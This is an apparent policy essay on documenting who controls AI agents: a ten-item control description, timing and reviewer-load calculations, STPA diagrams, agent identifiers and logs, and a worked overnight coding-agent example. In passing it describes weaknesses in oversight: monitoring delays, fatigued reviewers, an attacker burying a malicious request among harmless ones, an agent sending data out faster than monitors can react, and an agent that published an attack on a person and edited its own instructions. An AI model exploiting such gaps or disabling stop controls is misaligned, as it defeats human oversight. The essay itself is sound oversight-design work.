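Unlike a ship or a car, an AI agent has no physical body to stop. Someone can copy it in seconds, or it can start other agents and give each part of the task. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), software increasingly creates, clones and destroys short-lived agents so quickly that giving each one lasting credentials is impractical. An order to stop "the agent" may therefore reach only one of many. The supervisor may also be another program.

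Stopping an agent isn't always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in both and some in neither.

Control is also often divided between companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* describes agents built on HubSpot's platform as joint products. Neither HubSpot nor its customers could write a full description alone, because HubSpot can't anticipate everything the agents will be used for and the customers can't inspect the underlying model.

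### Ten items

Paragraph 8.6.2 of the MASS Code already calls for shipowners to provide about half the kinds of information a reader needs about an AI agent's control, and the rest come from the cases.

1. *The function.* At Presto, software turned speech into text and a person entered the order. A single entry for "taking orders" would have hidden this.
2. *Who determines the action.* Outsiders still can't tell whether the Matplotlib agent or its operator decided to publish the attack on Shambaugh.
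3. *Who can veto it beforehand.* In the espionage campaign, operators had to approve each escalation. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, where the agent always stops, from an escalation, where it stops only if it judges that it needs help. The description should specify which applies, because an agent that is wrongly confident won't ask.
4. *Who watches, and whether they can stop it.* Uber's operator in Tempe had to watch the road throughout, while Waymo's worker in Michigan only had to answer a question. "Human oversight" could describe both jobs.
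5. *Where they are, and over what link.* The Patriot crew had no full link to headquarters and so had a poorer picture of the airspace.
6. *How many systems each person watches.* Cruise had about one remote worker for every 15 to 20 cars. Under the MASS Code, as printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), a centre that operates several ships should have a staffing document for each one and a plan for sharing the watch between them.
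7. *The fallback.* The Code also asks owners to define in advance how a ship enters its fallback state and recovers from it, in a form that they can test. An agent's fallback should cover undoing its work too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives that job to whoever controls the computing environment.
8. *Who set the goal and the permissions.* The Matplotlib agent could edit its own standing instructions, so its operator's original settings may not have described it for long.
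9. *Who can change the mode, and how people can see the current one.* The crew of HMNZS *Manawanui* spent almost thirteen minutes without realising that the autopilot was on.
10. *Who answers for the result.* Only the operator faced charges after the crash in Tempe. British law avoids this by naming the company responsible for a self-driving car before anything goes wrong.

"Nobody" is an acceptable answer to several of these questions, and often the most informative one.

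### Whether anyone can intervene in time

A person who watches an agent and has a stop button can still be too late. Intervention is real only if

t_notice + t_communicate + t_decide + t_act < t_irreversible

The left side is the time people need to notice the problem, get a message to whoever can stop the action, make a decision and carry it out. The right side is how long the action takes to become irreversible. Both times start when the action starts.

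Suppose an agent emails customers, and an employee watches its activity on a screen that updates every minute. Noticing a bad email takes up to 60 seconds, telling the person with the stop button takes 5, deciding takes 30 and pressing the button takes 10, for a total of up to 105 seconds. If emails leave at once, nobody can stop a bad one in time. Delaying the action is often easier than getting people to respond faster. If the company holds each email in an outbox for two minutes, they have at least 15 seconds to spare.

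The result also depends on how the person notices the problem. In Tempe, the alarm came too late for anyone to react, but an operator watching the road would have had several seconds.

An approval gate meets the condition automatically, because the action can't start until someone approves it. But approval doesn't make the action easier to undo.

The slowest plausible times matter more than the averages, and monitoring can be very slow. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to model a coding agent inside a generic AI company. It found a monitoring delay of 30 minutes and reviews that took place only after a session had ended, so a warning could arrive after the company had accepted the agent's code. During a 30-minute delay, an agent that takes ten actions every 45 seconds would take 400 actions.

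### Whether reviewers have enough time

The timing condition covers one action, but reviewers may have hundreds waiting. Suppose a company has 20 agents, each of which makes 30 requests an hour, and a careful review takes 20 seconds:

20 × 30 × 20 seconds = 12,000 seconds = 3 hours 20 minutes of review per hour

The company needs at least four reviewers, even if none of them takes a break. A single reviewer would have six seconds per request, and the company could still truthfully say that a person approves every action.

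*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, advises companies to set a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The report also suggests planting known errors among the requests, then comparing the number that reviewers catch under a normal load with the number they catch when they have plenty of time.

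Sending more requests to a tired reviewer may make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one. When the reviewer received every action, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When software sent only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. The second figure includes dangerous actions that the reviewer never saw.

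Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and the simulation involved no real people. But the assumption is reasonable, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Unlike Turan's fresh reviewer, they also let most dangerous commands through from the start, so the simulation probably understates how many get through.

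An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious request among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, an attacker who used 50 harmless actions had a 40 per cent chance of success when 88 per cent of routine actions went to the reviewer, and no chance when 26 per cent did. A description should therefore include not only the number of reviewers but also how many requests they receive and how long they spend on each.

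### Drawing the control structure

Safety engineers already have a way to record who controls what, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They use it to look for hazards that come from interactions between a system's parts, as well as from parts that break. Its main guide is Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018).

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of every person, organisation and program with some control over the system, with the most authority at the top. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up, as *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates with a basic control loop. Next, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe, and finally they work out what could cause that.

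Failing to give a command can be unsafe. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which combined STPA with public registers of algorithms, gives the example of a person who has the power to overturn a program's bad recommendation but doesn't. A command can also come too late, a problem Carlucci and colleagues found with the order to shut down a coding agent. The people in charge might recognise the danger but have to wait for someone else's decision, or the warning might still be in a queue.

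A diagram of the shop's coding agent would have arrows down to the agent from the shop, the programmer and the monitoring model. Feedback arrows would run up to the monitoring model within seconds and to the programmer at 8 a.m. The diagram is more useful than a label because it makes gaps easy to spot. For example, someone with an arrow down but none up can give orders but can't see what the agent is doing.

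The feedback also has to be independent of the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person "can independently see into the loop". The reviewer in Carlucci and colleagues' model reads the agent's explanation alongside its code, and may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of whether the code is safe.

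Carlucci and colleagues also looked for gaps in what AI companies publish. The public documents mentioned the authority to pause or restrict an agent but not who held it. They identified someone who could expand an agent's deployment but nobody who could reduce it. People with that authority may exist inside the companies, as the researchers note, but an outsider who wanted an agent stopped wouldn't know whom to contact.

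STPA is already used elsewhere. The MASS Code refers to it as one way to assess a ship's risks, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that it could help AI companies decide which emergency procedures they need. But its results depend on judgement, so two teams could draw different diagrams of the same agent. A diagram based on documents also shows how people meant the controls to work, which may differ from how they actually work.

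### Identifiers and logs

To check a description against what happened, investigators need a way to tell agents apart. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. It would work like an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and lets people look up its maintenance history. The identifier could also link an instance to the one that created it and to any that it creates, so an investigator who found one misbehaving agent could trace the agents linked to it.

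According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), ordinary access tokens, which let a program into an online service, can't link an agent to its sub-agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests attaching an "agent card" with further information to an agent's identifier. The identifier could then connect an action to the agent's user, its developer and the company that deployed it.

Chan and colleagues note that someone could alter an identifier on its way to the recipient, forge one, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Digital signatures help, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that only one of its 30 agents, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests to websites by the end of 2025. Seven agents published stable details that a website could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

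*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, requires every log entry to identify who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, with what tool and under whose authority. Each entry should also list the rules the software checked at the time. If a log records only that "the agent decided" to do something, nobody can tell from it whether a person had delegated that decision.

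Under the MASS Code, a ship's logs should similarly be detailed enough to reconstruct its operations, including automated decisions, and owners should keep them for at least 30 days.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes using "canaries", or planted markers, to connect an agent's public behaviour with the records of the company that hosts its model. In the Matplotlib case, Shambaugh might have used them to learn whose account was behind the attack without going to court. To find out whether the account holder had ordered the attack, an investigator would also need a log of the operator's messages to the agent.

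A log records an approval the same way whether or not the person read the request, so it should include how long they spent on it. An approval after half a second is good evidence that they didn't read it. A log also can't show whether a stop button works if nobody has ever pressed it. The only way to find out is to press it and time how long the agent takes to stop. The agent must not be able to disable the button. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports, Singapore's guidance recommends running such controls separately from the agent.

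### The overnight coding agent

The online shop could describe its agent as follows. It needs two columns, because editing the code and publishing it are under different control.

| Item | Editing a copy of the code, 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. | Publishing to the live website |
|---|---|---|
| Who determines the action | The agent | The programmer |
| Who can veto it beforehand | Nobody | The programmer; the agent always has to wait |
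| Who watches and can stop it | The monitoring model; no person until 8 a.m. | The programmer and the monitoring model |
| Where, and over what link | The shop's servers; the programmer is at home and gets no alerts | The shop's office, over its own network |
| Systems per watcher | One agent | One agent, with one request each morning |
| Fallback | The agent stops, and the programmer can restore any earlier version | Without approval, nothing changes; after a bad release, the programmer restores the old page |
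| Goal and permissions | Programmer sets the goal; shop sets the permissions; developer sets the default limits | The same |
| Changing and seeing the mode | Only the shop's administrator can change it; the agent's control page shows it | The same |
| Who answers for the result | The head of engineering | The head of engineering |
| Time available | 30 days, while the shop keeps earlier versions | Unlimited before approval |
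| Evidence | Activity log; monthly test of the pause | Approval log, with time spent on each request |

The left-hand column shows that nobody watches the agent or can veto an edit. This is acceptable because the programmer will notice a bad edit within 14 hours and can undo it for 30 days, which easily meets the timing condition. A reader told only that the agent was Level 4 would not have known that it was unsupervised or why that was acceptable.

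Filling in the table can also show which functions are missing. If the agent can download free software from the internet, it can probably also send data out, and it could send a copy of the customer list in under a second. The monitoring model needs a few seconds to pause the agent and the programmer is asleep, so neither could stop it in time. The shop should either block the connection or limit it to a short list of approved sites, and add a third column to the table.

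### Whether companies would use it properly

The most obvious objection to such a description is its length. A company with 300 agents, each with three functions, would have to fill in 9,000 entries for the ten items alone. Zheng and colleagues keep their scheme to a few levels because people may ignore one that is too complex. The length is a real drawback, but many of a company's agents will share the same arrangement, and software could copy some entries from their permission settings. An agent that only drafts text for somebody to read needs little more than a line.

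Vague answers are a bigger problem. A company could write that "appropriate staff monitor the agent", which is no more informative than an autonomy level. Many companies don't provide even that much. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries.

Words such as "risky" don't help much either. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the reviewers agreed only moderately about which of 125 actions were safe (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A rule that a person must approve "risky actions" could mean quite different things in two companies. A rule that names the actions, such as "any payment, and any change to the live website", is much harder to misread.

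A good entry is specific enough that someone could prove it wrong. It gives a job title, the agent's stopping time in seconds and the date of the last test. An auditor could then press the stop button and time how long the agent takes to stop, or plant a bad request and see who refuses it.

The description also records what an agent is allowed to do, which can differ from what it does. OpenAI could have filled in every item for its cybersecurity evaluation in good faith, and it would have entered "none" for each agent's links to other agents. *Operational Identity* (2026) discusses a similar gap between what an agent is "declared to be" and what people observe it doing. People can find such a gap afterwards from logs, and might find it beforehand by trying to break the barriers, but they can't find it from the description alone.

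Descriptions also go out of date. Carlucci and colleagues describe how controls could weaken without any single failure. Exceptions to the permissions accumulate, somebody removes monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, and a new model replaces the one the monitors were set up for. A description should therefore expire when the model, tools or permissions change. Even a current description would not show whether the person with the veto understands the system, as the "tracing" condition for meaningful human control requires.

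Finally, most people will never read a table with eleven rows, so they need a short label. The shop could have one backed by the full record, much as a MASS certificate has a record attached. Carlucci and colleagues propose something similar for AI companies, with summary figures for the public and full data for an auditor under confidentiality. They propose this for security, because details of what a company monitors would help an attacker, but the same division would keep the public part short.

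A short label can use words instead of a number. In Czupi and Shi's experiment, people shown plain names and reminders understood their own role in the car better than people shown marketing names. The shop's label could be "Edits code unattended; an employee approves publishing". A customer or a new employee could understand that without knowing any scheme, and an auditor could check both parts against the record. The shorter label "Human-approved" would be true only of the publishing.
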